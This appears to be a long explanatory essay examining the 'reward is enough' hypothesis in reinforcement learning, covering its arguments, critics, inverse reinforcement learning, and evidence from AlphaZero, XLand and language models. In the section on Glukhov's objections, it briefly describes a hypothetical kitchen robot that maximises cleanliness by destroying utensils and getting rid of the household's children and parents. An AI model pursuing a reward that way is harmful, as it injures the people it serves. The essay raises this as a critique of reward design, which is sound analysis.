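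Giving the walk and the breakfast the same number can misrepresent someone who is undecided between them. Philosophers test this by slightly improving one option, which would make it better than the other if the two were equally good. But this person may prefer the breakfast with an extra cup of coffee to the breakfast without it, and still be undecided between the walk and the improved breakfast. No assignment of numbers fits all three of these attitudes.

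A defender can reply that people choose between such things every day, and that an agent has to do something. But a choice isn't always evidence of a preference. Someone who has to choose between two careers may pick one without believing it is better than the other or exactly as good. A reward that gave it a higher number would misdescribe her goal.

The mathematician Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962. A designer could do something similar with several rewards, counting one policy as better than another only if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. This would express the judge's goal more faithfully than a single reward could, but the agent would need some other way to choose between policies that the rule doesn't rank. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan recommend that designers learn what the five conditions exclude. They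 don't propose giving up rewards because of this problem, but they recommend that researchers also study other ways of describing goals, including constraints, logical statements and open-ended goals. They add that preferences are only one way of describing goals, so some goals might not be expressible as preferences, and the theorem wouldn't apply to them.

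## The reward-is-enough hypothesis and its argument

Many goals can be expressed as rewards, even if some can't. Silver and colleagues ask what an agent would need to pursue one of those goals well. They start by describing intelligence as "a flexible ability to achieve goals", quoting McCarthy's definition as an example of this view. They then formalize it as reinforcement learning, with a reward in place of the goal and an environment in place of the world. Unlike Legg and Hutter, they give the agent limited memory and make it act in real time.

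"Reward is enough" proposes the hypothesis that "Intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of ..." of an agent acting in an environment. To subserve something is to be a means to it.

Silver and colleagues claim that abilities will appear even when the reward measures something practical that seems unrelated to them, such as food or cleanliness. They distinguish this from the much weaker claim that a designer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example with a reward for every correctly named object or grammatical sentence.

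### The squirrel, the kitchen robot and the pebble collector

Silver and colleagues argue that if a squirrel's reward is simply not being hungry, it needs a brain that can recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them and remember the hiding places. It also needs enough social intelligence to mislead other squirrels about where its stores are. Even handling nuts takes skill, because they vary in size and shape and lie under leaves or in soil, and the squirrel has to collect them in wind and snow with a body that ages and gets injured.

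The kitchen robot in "Reward Is Enough" receives a reward for cleanliness, perhaps as judged by a person who occasionally inspects the kitchen. It has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones despite clutter and glare, and remember where they are. Language helps it predict messes from what people say, and social intelligence helps it encourage young children to make less mess.

The third agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. It could begin by learning to recognise pebbles and find its way to beaches. To collect more, it would have to understand how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, and perhaps found a corporation.

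The argument behind these examples has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a rich environment, such as the natural world, an agent needs many different abilities to get as much reward as possible.
2. An agent that maximises its reward must have whatever abilities this requires.
3. The reward itself can be simple, because the demand for these abilities comes from the environment.
4. Therefore, one simple reward can call forth perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities we associate with intelligence.

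An agent that maximises reward must, almost as a matter of logic, have the abilities that maximising it requires. The argument depends mainly on whether rich environments require so many abilities, and Silver and colleagues argue that they do by going through the abilities one at a time.

### Language

By 2021, programs trained to predict the next word had made progress on grammar, summarising and dialogue, which researchers had often treated as separate problems. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this success but doubt that prediction alone covers everything people do with language. When two people carry an awkward object, they talk, point and adjust their grip, and their words make sense only together with what they see and feel. Speech also has consequences, so a salesperson learns which words sell and a politician learns which ones win votes. What is worth saying depends on the speaker's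 situation, and talking takes time, so a farmer who discusses farming has less time to farm. People also have to talk about things that no existing text covers, such as a new disease.

In reinforcement learning, speaking is a sequence of actions and listening is a sequence of observations, so language needs no special treatment. An agent gets more reward as its language improves. An agent that understands a warning can avoid harm, and one that can say "fetch" to a dog can get an object without walking over to it. With more language, an agent can follow directions to food, give instructions for growing it, or bargain for it, and can build relationships that make later bargaining easier.

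These examples depend on somebody else who already understands. The warning has to come from another agent, and the command works only on a trained dog. The argument therefore explains well why a child or a robot would learn the language of the people around it. It is less convincing about how language began, since nobody would have understood the first speaker. Silver and colleagues allow the environment to contain other learning agents, so a language could develop gradually among them, but that explanation depends on how a whole group learns.

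### General intelligence

Silver and colleagues define general intelligence as "the ability to flexibly achieve a variety of goals in different contexts". Researchers such as Legg and Hutter measure it across many separate environments. Silver and colleagues think a single reward in a single, sufficiently varied environment is enough.

An animal lives one continuous life, but it has to forage, fight and flee. A fruit-eating animal may find a new tree every day, and it may also get injured or face a drought or an invasive species. Nobody tells it when one task ends and another begins, so it has to apply what it learned in earlier situations to the current one. A machine rewarded only for keeping its battery charged might need as many different skills if it faced varied enough situations.

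In this argument, the "variety of goals" has become a variety of subgoals. The animal is flexible about how to get its reward but not about which reward to pursue. A pebble collector that can run a corporation probably has most of the skills to run a hospital, but it will run one only if that leads to more pebbles.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, concede that a single reward doesn't seem to produce an AI that people can steer towards whatever they want. They suggest letting the reward depend on the user's request. If a user asks for help getting fitter, the reward could combine her heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and if she asks for help with Spanish, it could be her exam results. The system would then correct its choice of measurements according to how satisfied she is. Silver and Sutton add that we can still see her feedback as one overall reward, which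 the agent pursues through the measurements.

In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander (2021) considers an ability that *Reward is enough* doesn't discuss, that of designing reinforcement learning agents. If people can do this, a general AI should be able to as well, so Alexander asks whether any environment gives agents a reason to do it. The pebble collector's environment may be one, since an agent that could build learning machines to gather pebbles would end up with more of them. But an agent might never acquire the ability, even where it would be useful.

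### One objective instead of many

AI researchers have often given each ability its own objective. A vision program minimises labelling errors, for example, and a language program minimises errors in predicting words. Silver and colleagues think a single reward gives a better understanding of these abilities because it explains why an agent has them. A reward for survival explains why telling crocodiles from logs matters, while an objective for that task only describes the ability.

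The two kinds of objective can also rank agents differently. Suppose that 10 of the 100 shapes floating in a river are crocodiles and the rest are logs. One swimmer's only errors are mistaking two crocodiles for logs, so she is right 98 per cent of the time. A more nervous swimmer recognises every crocodile but also mistakes ten logs for crocodiles, so he is right 90 per cent of the time. The first swimmer is more accurate, but the second is more likely to survive. Silver and colleagues add that the harm from such a mistake depends on whether the agent is walking or swimming, which an objective for perception alone would leave out.

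A single reward also makes it easier to integrate abilities. Looking for predators takes time and energy that an animal could use for eating. If looking and eating had separate objectives, somebody would have to decide how to balance them, but a single reward measures both on the same scale. Vamplew and colleagues, who favor a list of rewards over a single one, accept the hypothesis for knowledge, learning and imitation but dispute it for other abilities.

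McGill lecture slides on the 2021 paper call it a "thought experiment" and suggest that a better title might be "Interaction + Goals are enough". Replacing rewards with goals would make the argument less vulnerable to the problems with expressing goals as rewards. None of the argument's steps requires the goal to be a single number, so it would work equally well for an agent with a list of rewards or a goal stated in logic.

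However, a useful ability need not have arisen because it was useful. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), a critical reply to the paper, cites an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. The triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice are an unavoidable result of building with arches. They were decorated afterwards, so finely that they might seem to be there for the decoration. Some animal abilities may likewise be by-products of others. This is easier to check in a machine, because researchers can retrain it in an environment where the ability brings no reward and see whether the ability still appears.

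### What a good but imperfect agent needs

The argument is about agents that maximise reward, but real agents fall short of that. A squirrel that can't recognise nuts will starve, while one that can't bluff may lose only a few nuts. To apply the argument to real agents, we need to know which abilities are necessary for doing fairly well.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this kind for one ability, predicting the effects of actions. They considered agents that can be given many goals, each with several steps. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. If an agent does nearly as well as the best possible agent on enough of these goals, its choices reveal an accurate model of its environment.

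The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two incompatible outcomes. Suppose again that each search by the can-collecting robot has an even chance of lowering its battery from high to low. A researcher tells the robot to search ten times with a high battery, recharging whenever the battery drops. The robot must choose in advance whether success will mean at most k drops or more than k. The best choice is "more than k" when k is 4 or less, and "at most k" when k is 5 or more. By seeing where the robot switches, the researcher can tell that it treats the chance of a drop as about a half, without looking at its program.

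Richens and colleagues show that the error in a probability P extracted in a similar way is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In this bound, n is the maximum number of steps in a goal, and δ (delta) is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of up to 51 steps and about 0.03 for goals of up to 501 steps. An agent that can pursue long goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails. But an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model.

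In an experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment from these agents, even though each agent failed completely at some goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version of the result that requires good performance only on average. He also extends it to agents that can't observe everything, which must have a kind of memory. He stresses that an agent need not make distinctions that its task never tests.

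These results partly justify replacing "maximises" with "does well" in the argument, but only for one ability. They also assume that the agent is already good at many different multi-step goals. Silver and colleagues expect a single reward in a rich environment to require this, but the theorems don't show that it does. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies a setting closer to an animal's life, in which nobody tells the agent which task it faces. The agent has only its own experience to go on, so whatever it knows about the world must be in its memory.

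### Explanation, robustness and learning

Silver and colleagues make three claims that are easy to run together:

- **Explanation:** animals and machines have abilities such as perception and memory because these abilities help them get reward.
- **Robustness:** many different rewards would produce similar abilities, so intelligence doesn't depend on a carefully designed reward.
- **Learning:** powerful agents that learn by trial and error in rich environments will in practice become generally intelligent.

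To support the claim that its hypothesis is robust to the choice of reward, "Reward is enough" points out that a squirrel would need much the same skills to live as long as possible, avoid pain or have many offspring. The kitchen robot's reward could likewise be how healthily its owners eat or how much they praise it. But some rewards demand very little even in a rich environment. If the pebble reward stopped after ten pebbles, a walk on the beach would be enough to earn all of it. Heavy discounting also reduces what a reward demands. With γ at 0.9, a pebble collected a hundred steps from now is worth less than 1/30,000 of one collected now, so founding a corporation would not be worthwhile. The claim is more plausible for rewards that never run out and for agents that care about the distant future.

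The claim about learning doesn't follow from the explanation, because maximising reward can require an ability that we have no reason to expect trial and error to produce. Suppose an agent gets a reward for opening a safe with a ten-digit code. To maximise its reward, it must enter the right code, but a learner that tries one code per second would need more than 300 years to try them all.

Silver and colleagues accept that learning can fail in artificial environments like this one, and they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent will need. They present their claim about learning as a conjecture about complex environments, and cite game-playing programs such as AlphaZero as early evidence. They also argue that if an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to get more reward, it must eventually acquire every ability that its environment repeatedly requires. But it is uncertain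 whether agents can keep improving in this way. A pebble collector might have to neglect its beach for months to set up a quarry, and would seem to be doing worse in the meantime. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of tasks in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world.

Silver and colleagues accept that an agent may need some innate knowledge, which comes from evolution in animals and from designers in machines. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. But Silver and colleagues think innate knowledge can cover only a small part of what an agent might need. An early human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and a brain doesn't have room for detailed knowledge of every possible life. An agent has to learn more when its environment is richer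 and its life is longer.

TechTalks wrongly attributes to "Reward is enough" the view that learning starts from a blank slate. TechTalks's main objection is that reward can only select among behaviours that something else has produced, so a mouse thrown into a cave won't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. Part of the mouse's problem is its body, which reinforcement learning treats as part of the environment. Because the mouse has no wings, its brain doesn't need the ability to fly to maximise reward. But the objection counts against the paper's claim about learning, because an agent can't learn from the rewards of a behaviour it never tries.

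An agent can also learn from signals besides reward. Silver and colleagues mention agents that predict future observations and plan with those predictions, and agents that learn by watching others. These signals can make learning much faster, but reward still determines whether the agent has done well.

### Sutton's answers to Stephen Hanson

Sutton explained the paper to Stephen Hanson, a psychologist at Rutgers University with a background in animal behaviour, in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). Hanson had expected more about the internal models that minds use, and thought reward couldn't be sufficient without them. Sutton answered, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." He was fully in favour of models. He said an agent needs a model to get reward, so specifying the reward is enough to drive its creation.

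Sutton compared this with the levels of explanation proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr. The top level describes what a system computes and why, the middle level its representations and algorithms, and the bottom level its physical parts. Sutton placed reinforcement learning at the top and the dispute between neural networks and symbolic rules in the middle. His answer is narrower than the paper, which also conjectures about a solution, trial-and-error learning. He also told Hanson that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition", which makes the hypothesis sound less like a discovery.

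Hanson was reminded of the behaviourism of B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour by its history of rewards. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, also finds that the hypothesis overlaps substantially with radical behaviourism. Sutton admitted that he hadn't studied the controversy over behaviourism carefully, but he said that reinforcement learning researchers constantly study what goes on inside the mind. This is a good answer to the charge that they ignore the mind, but it doesn't address Hanson's example of a child who says "we go to the store" and, when her mother corrects her to "went", insists on "go". It is hard to identify the reward that teaches children grammar in such cases.

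Hanson also thought that many human activities, such as singing and dancing, seemed to have no reward behind them. Sutton strongly disagreed and pointed to the complexity that evolution has produced from reproduction alone. He explained that an agent's value function can guide it long before any reward arrives, as when a chess player senses that she is winning. Similarly, a scientist who wins a grant feels good because he now expects a better future. Sutton said that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signals such changes in expectation and is not itself the reward.

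At the end, Hanson described experiments in which animals had learned to press a lever for food. When researchers put a bowl of free food in the cage, the animals ignored it and kept pressing the lever. They ate some of the free food when the lever was locked, but kept going back to check the lever. Hanson took this as a sign that rewards have more than one dimension. Sutton replied that we don't know what our own rewards are, and that they probably include understanding the world for its own sake. He wanted to keep the idea that reward is a single number for as long as he could, as his "null hypothesis".

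If Sutton is right about understanding, people are directly rewarded for learning about the world, whereas the pebble collector would have to discover from its reward for pebbles alone that learning is worthwhile. The human case therefore gives less support to the claim that almost any simple reward is enough to produce intelligence.

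## Is the hypothesis true of any behaviour whatever?

When Hanson described animals that kept pressing a lever for food even with a bowl of free food beside them, Sutton replied that we don't know what our own rewards are. That may be true, but if we can always suppose another reward, no behaviour could count against the idea that animals and people maximise reward. Some critics think the reward-is-enough hypothesis has this problem.

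### A reward for every policy

Take any policy that doesn't involve chance, however pointless it is, and define a reward function from it:

R(s, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, which is the most this reward function allows. With γ at 0.9, its return is 10. If it departs from the policy once, at the first step, its return is 9, and every further departure lowers the return further. The policy therefore maximises reward, and no other policy does as well from every state.

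*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) discusses a version of this argument from the AI researcher Rohin Shah. A creature that just twitches on the ground maximises a utility function that gives 1 whenever the creature does what it in fact does. So we can't conclude that an agent pursues goals in any ordinary sense just because it maximises some utility function.

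Policies that involve chance are slightly harder to fit. Suppose a robot searches with probability 0.7 and otherwise waits. Any Markov reward that makes this policy optimal must make searching and waiting equally good, so it makes constant searching optimal too. A reward can still make the robot's behaviour the only optimal one if we include the result of each random draw in the state.

An even simpler reward function gives zero for every action in every state. Every policy then has a return of zero, so all are optimal, and the twitching creature maximises reward as well as a squirrel that remembers where it buried its nuts.

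This is consistent with the finding that Markov rewards can't express some tasks. Alice couldn't find a reward that made both of Bob's acceptable policies better than the rest, but here the reward only has to make one policy the best.

### Working out rewards from behaviour

The same fact complicates inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to discover what an agent wants by watching it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) tried to find the reward function behind behaviour they assumed to be optimal. A key difficulty was that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The zero reward always fits, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out.

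Less silly rewards can also mislead an observer. Suppose the can-collecting robot gets 1 for recharging, which it can do only when its battery is low, and nothing for anything else. With the same probabilities as before and γ at 0.9, its best policy is to search when the battery is high, because searching runs the battery down, and to recharge as soon as the battery is low. An observer who saw this behaviour would naturally assume that the robot was rewarded for collecting cans, although the cans are a by-product.

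Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. This excludes the zero reward, which doesn't separate policies. But it can't guarantee the right answer about the robot, because the true reward may not be the one that separates the policies most sharply.

An engineer could settle the matter by adding a switch that drains the battery at once. The robot would press it if it wanted to recharge, but not if it wanted cans. Watching an agent in more environments can therefore reduce the ambiguity. Randomness in an agent's choices can also help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward, but they offer a solution for problems with entropy regularisation, which gives agents an incentive to keep their choices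 somewhat random. How often such an agent takes a second-best action can show how much worse that action is.

These methods assume that the observer knows how well the agent pursues its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They treat a person as a pair (p, R) of a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, and a reward function R. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer who sees only the policy has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

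Consider a woman who plays chess with her neighbour every week and usually loses. She may want to win and play badly, or she may want to lose and play for that quite well. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. In particular, three silly pairs always fit:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward is.
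- The reward is 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for the others, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for each action the person takes and 0 for the others, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A fourth pair reverses both the true reward and the true planner. If the woman wants to win but has certain weaknesses as a player, her moves also fit a reward for losing, paired with a planner that has the same weaknesses but treats every reward as its opposite.

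It seems natural to choose the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. They measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, as Legg and Hutter did for environments. Given any pair that fits, a short program can recover the policy π by applying the planner to the reward. Another short program can turn the policy into any of the three silly pairs. For some small constant c, therefore,

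K(any pair that fits) ≥ K(π) − c

K(a silly pair) ≤ K(π) + c

No explanation can be much simpler than the silly ones. The reversed pair is also about as complex as the true one, since adding two minus signs takes only a few more symbols. These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, but they can fail in a language designed to give the true pair a very short name.

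Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that the explanation we would consider reasonable is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to state exactly how irrational the person is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of this bias for each product, along with hundreds of other biases.

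People still regularly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. Economists make one such assumption, that people choose rationally, when they infer preferences from choices. This often works, but someone who fails to achieve a goal she could have achieved didn't necessarily want to fail.

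The squirrel's behaviour alone therefore can't show that its brain maximises satiation. Researchers also need to limit the possible rewards in advance. Orseau and colleagues did this when they allowed an agent only four goals, one for each balloon. If they had also allowed the goal of doing exactly what the triangle did, that goal would have perfectly explained even its random wandering.

### Circular, or merely too broad?

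In his TechTalks reply, Roitblat calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He reduces the argument to three propositions: that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that maximising reward is the measure of success in achieving them. He concludes that Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to maximise reward and then use maximising reward to explain it. He compares them to the student in Molière's play who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

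He also restates the argument in terms of money. Accumulating a lot of money is enough to be wealthy, but since that is the definition of being wealthy, the claim doesn't explain how to get rich.

The charge is right about one part of the argument. If we replace goals with rewards in McCarthy's definition, an agent that is good at maximising reward through its own computation is intelligent by definition. But the hypothesis also covers abilities such as memory and language, which we can define and test for without mentioning reward. Even in Roitblat's example, the claim that anyone who gets rich in a modern city must learn arithmetic would be informative and possibly false.

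Roitblat's second complaint is that rewards explain behaviour only after the fact. He takes an example from the linguist Noam Chomsky's attack on Skinner. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to assume that the person had previously been rewarded for saying so in response to some feature of the painting. But the viewer could equally have said "hideous" or suggested lunch, and Skinner would have assumed a different history of rewards.

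Gould and Lewontin made the same complaint about biology. One theory was that the Aztecs practised human sacrifice because they were short of meat. However, other protein was readily available, and the people who ate the victims were privileged and already had enough food. Roitblat uses the example to warn against inventing a purpose for everything. It also shows that evidence can count against such explanations. A claim that some ability serves a particular reward can be tested in the same way.

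Glukhov calls the hypothesis a *reductio ad lucrum*, a reduction of everything to profit. He sees it as a descendant of *Homo economicus*, the economists' model of a person who rationally pursues wealth. He argues that the typical innovator can expect little or no financial gain, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society, and that many criminals would earn more over their lives by doing something else. If the reward is money, these people don't maximise it.

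A defender can add other rewards, such as a sense of calling or personal fulfilment. Glukhov replies that the reward must then include so much of the innovator's circumstances that nobody can say what she is maximising or how she would know she was maximising it. Anyone who explains human behaviour by reward faces this dilemma, because the explanation is often false if the reward is narrow and empty if the reward can expand as needed. The dilemma doesn't affect the kitchen robot in the same way, because an engineer has written down its reward.

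Glukhov separately objects that the kitchen robot could maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils and getting rid of the pets, the children and their parents. This is mainly an objection to the reward, and the robot would still need considerable perception and planning to do this. But the example weakens the argument about particular abilities, because a robot that removes the children needs much less social intelligence than one that has to win them over.

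Glukhov's comparison with behaviourism is closer than the one with economics. Stimuli correspond to states, responses to actions, and reinforcement to reward. Silver and colleagues say that reinforcement learning differs because it lets an agent build and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that even radical behaviourists accepted that organisms have internal states, but considered them secondary to an organism's history and genes. If he is right, the two views are closer than Silver and colleagues suggest. The hypothesis could still be true, but it would need a better account of the cases that behaviourists failed to explain.

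### Rewards that nobody chose for the purpose

Silver and colleagues accept that a suitable reward can encode any behaviour, and cite the economist Gérard Debreu's 1954 work on representing preferences with numbers. They call their own claim "much stronger" because it concerns rewards that nobody chose in order to produce the abilities associated with intelligence.

A designer's intentions are a poor test of which rewards should count, although they would exclude the construction that gives a reward of 1 for each prescribed action. A publisher might reward a program for each grammatical sentence because readers buy grammatical books, while a linguist might use the same reward to teach grammar. The program would learn the same thing in both cases.

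Comparing the length of the reward with the length of the behaviour works better. The constructed reward has to list the right action for every state, so it is about as long as the policy. The pebble collector's reward fits in one line, but a policy for running a quarry and a corporation would fill many volumes. If a one-line reward leads to such a policy, most of the policy's content must come from the environment and the learner, and the hypothesis is then a claim about them.

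That claim can still become empty if its defenders can adjust everything except the reward. Silver and colleagues write that reward maximisation will produce social intelligence "if an environment needs social intelligence". If an agent fails to develop it, a defender can say that the environment didn't need it. They also describe a good agent as one that successfully maximises reward, perhaps with algorithms not yet discovered. A defender can therefore say instead that the agent wasn't good enough. Their answer to the charge of triviality is incomplete until someone fixes the environment and the learner as well as the reward.

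### Four claims of increasing strength

The phrase "reward is enough" can express at least four different claims.

| Claim | Can it be false? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Some reward fits the behaviour. | No | Nothing |
| If an environment demands an ability, any agent that maximises reward there has it. | Not in general, but claims about what a particular environment demands can be false | An agent without the ability that gets as much reward as any other |
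| A simple reward, fixed in advance, produces the ability in a learner with limited memory and time. | Yes, once someone specifies the learner and how long it has | Learners that still lack the ability at the end of the trial, although it would have earned them more |
| Reward produces the ability without built-in knowledge or human data. | Yes | Learners that acquire the ability only when they have this help |

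The claim about demanding environments is true almost as a matter of logic, so only claims about what a given environment demands can be tested. Observers easily overestimate these demands. Glukhov points out that a honeycomb looks like an engineer's work, but many bees produce it together, each following a simple built-in rule. He also cites models of stock markets in which traders with no intelligence behave believably, because the rules of the market account for most of their behaviour.

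Plants raise a harder problem. Glukhov notes that they are the most successful organisms on Earth by total mass, with bacteria a distant second. An oak thrives without a brain in the same forest as the squirrel. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that the body counts as part of the environment, so the oak and the squirrel face different problems. That answer is consistent, but it means that whether a rich natural world requires intelligence depends on the agent's body.

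To test the claim about learners, a researcher would have to choose the reward, the environment, the learner's size and the length of training before starting. Suppose she rewards a learner for collecting pebbles on a simulated coast where other agents know the best beaches, and predicts that it will learn to ask them for directions. If it never does, she could check whether asking would have helped by adding the ability by hand to a copy of the learner and seeing whether the copy collects more pebbles. If it does, the learning failed; if not, she was wrong to think the environment required the ability.

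One failure of this kind is evidence against only the learner that failed. Silver and colleagues set no time limit, so their conjecture about powerful learners is much easier to confirm than to refute. A single clear success would support it, while sceptics would have to show that better and better learners keep failing.

Taken literally, the claim about learning without help is false, because every learner starts with something. Roitblat makes this point about AlphaZero, which DeepMind described as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Its designers gave it the rules, a way of representing the board, a list of possible moves and a method for searching them. It never had to learn that players take turns, or which actions count as moves. Roitblat doubts that it could learn Monopoly.

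Such help is easy to overlook. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a neural network to form the past tense of English verbs, apparently with a general learning method. Roitblat reports that Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever later showed that the researchers' representation of the sounds already contained the information the network needed. Skinner's pigeons had a similar advantage, because a pigeon in a dark box will peck at a lit key even without a reward.

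Roitblat concludes that reward is enough only if it works without such constraints. This argument refutes only the strictest version of the hypothesis, which Silver and colleagues don't claim. Researchers could usefully test a weaker version by removing one kind of help at a time and measuring how much more experience the learner needs, or whether it still learns at all. If a system learns from human text before it receives any reward, its command of language is poor evidence that reward alone can produce language.

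The official wording, that intelligence "can be understood as" serving reward, is close to the two claims that are hard to refute. The conjecture about powerful learners is the claim about simple rewards and limited learners. Critics can therefore call the hypothesis both empty and false without contradicting themselves, as long as they mean different claims.

### A research programme to judge by its fruits

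A defender can also treat the hypothesis as advice on how to do research, instead of as a single claim to verify or refute. The advice is to look for the reward that an ability serves and to build general learners rather than a separate system for each ability. On this view, we should judge the hypothesis by what researchers achieve with it.

This is a fair way to treat very general ideas, and Silver and colleagues mention two possible precedents, fitness in biology and utility maximisation in the study of rational behaviour. If "the fittest" just means the organisms that leave the most offspring, then saying that the fittest leave the most offspring is trivial. The idea is useful because biologists can measure fitness-related traits separately from the number of offspring. For example, they can find which beaks will crack the seeds that remain after a drought and, before counting any chicks,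 predict which birds will breed.

Utility is a more mixed precedent. Economists can find a utility function for any consistent set of choices, so they get informative predictions only by adding assumptions, such as that people care only about money. Some of those predictions have been useful and others have failed. Glukhov praises the philosopher John Stuart Mill for limiting political economy to what people do in pursuit of wealth, and considers such limits a sign of a solid hypothesis. He accepts that *Homo economicus* is still useful within its limits. Silver and colleagues set no such limit on their hypothesis, which they apply to all intelligence.

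Both precedents suggest that the programme will be fruitful where researchers specify the reward before they look at the behaviour. This is easy with machines, because an engineer chooses the reward, but much harder with people. Silver and colleagues cite Go as an early success. Researchers had studied openings, shapes, tactics and endgames with different methods and objectives, and AlphaZero learned to combine all of them from a reward for winning.

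A fair comparison with other programmes must include their successes too. If systems that first learn from human text keep acquiring language sooner and with fewer resources than systems that learn from reward alone, researchers will have a good reason to start with text, even though this won't show that reward could never be enough.

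## What the evidence says about learning from reward

Silver and colleagues conjectured that reward-maximising learners would become broadly intelligent, but most of their evidence came from games. They cited programs that had learned Go, chess and Atari video games, along with robots that had learned to grip objects, and admitted that these tasks were far narrower than an animal's life. Since then, developers have built the AI systems with the widest abilities by training them first to predict human text and then with reinforcement learning. This makes the conjecture harder to test, because any given ability may come from the text rather than the reward.

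### AlphaZero and the advantages of a board game

AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the last move of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It began with random moves and played about 44 million games of chess against itself, which would take a person about 5,000 years at one game an hour without stopping. In 2018 DeepMind reported a match of 1,000 games in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times and lost 6 times.

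AlphaZero was rewarded only for the result of each game, not for any particular skill. In Go, it still discovered new openings, used surprising shapes and learned to play safe when it was ahead. In chess, the same algorithm learned about piece mobility and king safety. This is good evidence that a single reward can produce many connected skills.

However, board games make learning unusually easy. AlphaZero played against itself, so even when it played terribly, it won about half of the games that weren't draws and never went long without a reward. It also knew the rules, so its search could work out exactly what the board would look like after a series of moves. A squirrel can't predict exactly what will happen when it jumps to a new branch, and it may not survive a mistake.

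DeepMind used more human help in StarCraft II, a video game in which players see only part of the map and act in real time. It first trained its program AlphaStar to imitate human players, then used reinforcement learning.

### When rewards are rare

In 2015 DeepMind reported results for DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen image and the score. It reached at least 75 per cent of a professional tester's score on more than half of the 49 games, but scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

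The first points in that game, which many children can play, come from picking up a key. To reach it, the player has to climb down ladders, jump to a rope and avoid a rolling skull. Even if this took only 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, there would be 4²⁰ possible sequences, or about a trillion. As with the safe and its ten-digit code, a player who chose at random would almost never find the right one, and until it did, no action would seem better than any other.

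By 2020 DeepMind's program Agent57 had beaten the standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari collection. The earlier failure was therefore due to the particular learners, as a defender of the conjecture would expect. But the game's own score wasn't enough for Agent57 either, and it succeeded partly because it also rewarded itself for novelty. The same method worked for every game, but it had to be trained separately on each one, and each trained player could play only that game.

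### XLand

A few months after the paper by Silver and colleagues appeared online, DeepMind published *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), which tested whether one agent could learn many tasks. The agents acted in XLand, a collection of simulated worlds with ramps, coloured objects and other players. Each agent received a description of its goal, such as being near a certain object, and a reward of 1 at every step on which the goal was met.

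Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 200 billion steps. At ten decisions a second, that would take a person more than 600 years. DeepMind then tested the agents on games it had left out of training, including hide and seek and capture the flag. The agents earned some reward on every automatically generated test task except a handful that were impossible even for people. When they didn't know what to do, they often moved objects around until they met the goal.

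These agents had no human examples to copy, so XLand is better evidence than AlphaZero that learning from reward can produce skills that carry over to new tasks. But the designers supplied much of the variety through a training system that gave the agents hundreds of thousands of goals and kept selecting tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. Silver and colleagues expect variety to come from one reward in one rich world, where nobody selects the next task. XLand doesn't test that. Its worlds also all had the same physics and no human language.

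### What language models learned without a reward

Language models gained the widest abilities, such as translating, writing programs and answering examination questions, from basic training that only taught them to predict text, not from reward. DeepSeek-V3-Base, a Chinese model from 2024, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Before any reinforcement learning, it scored 87.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to physics.

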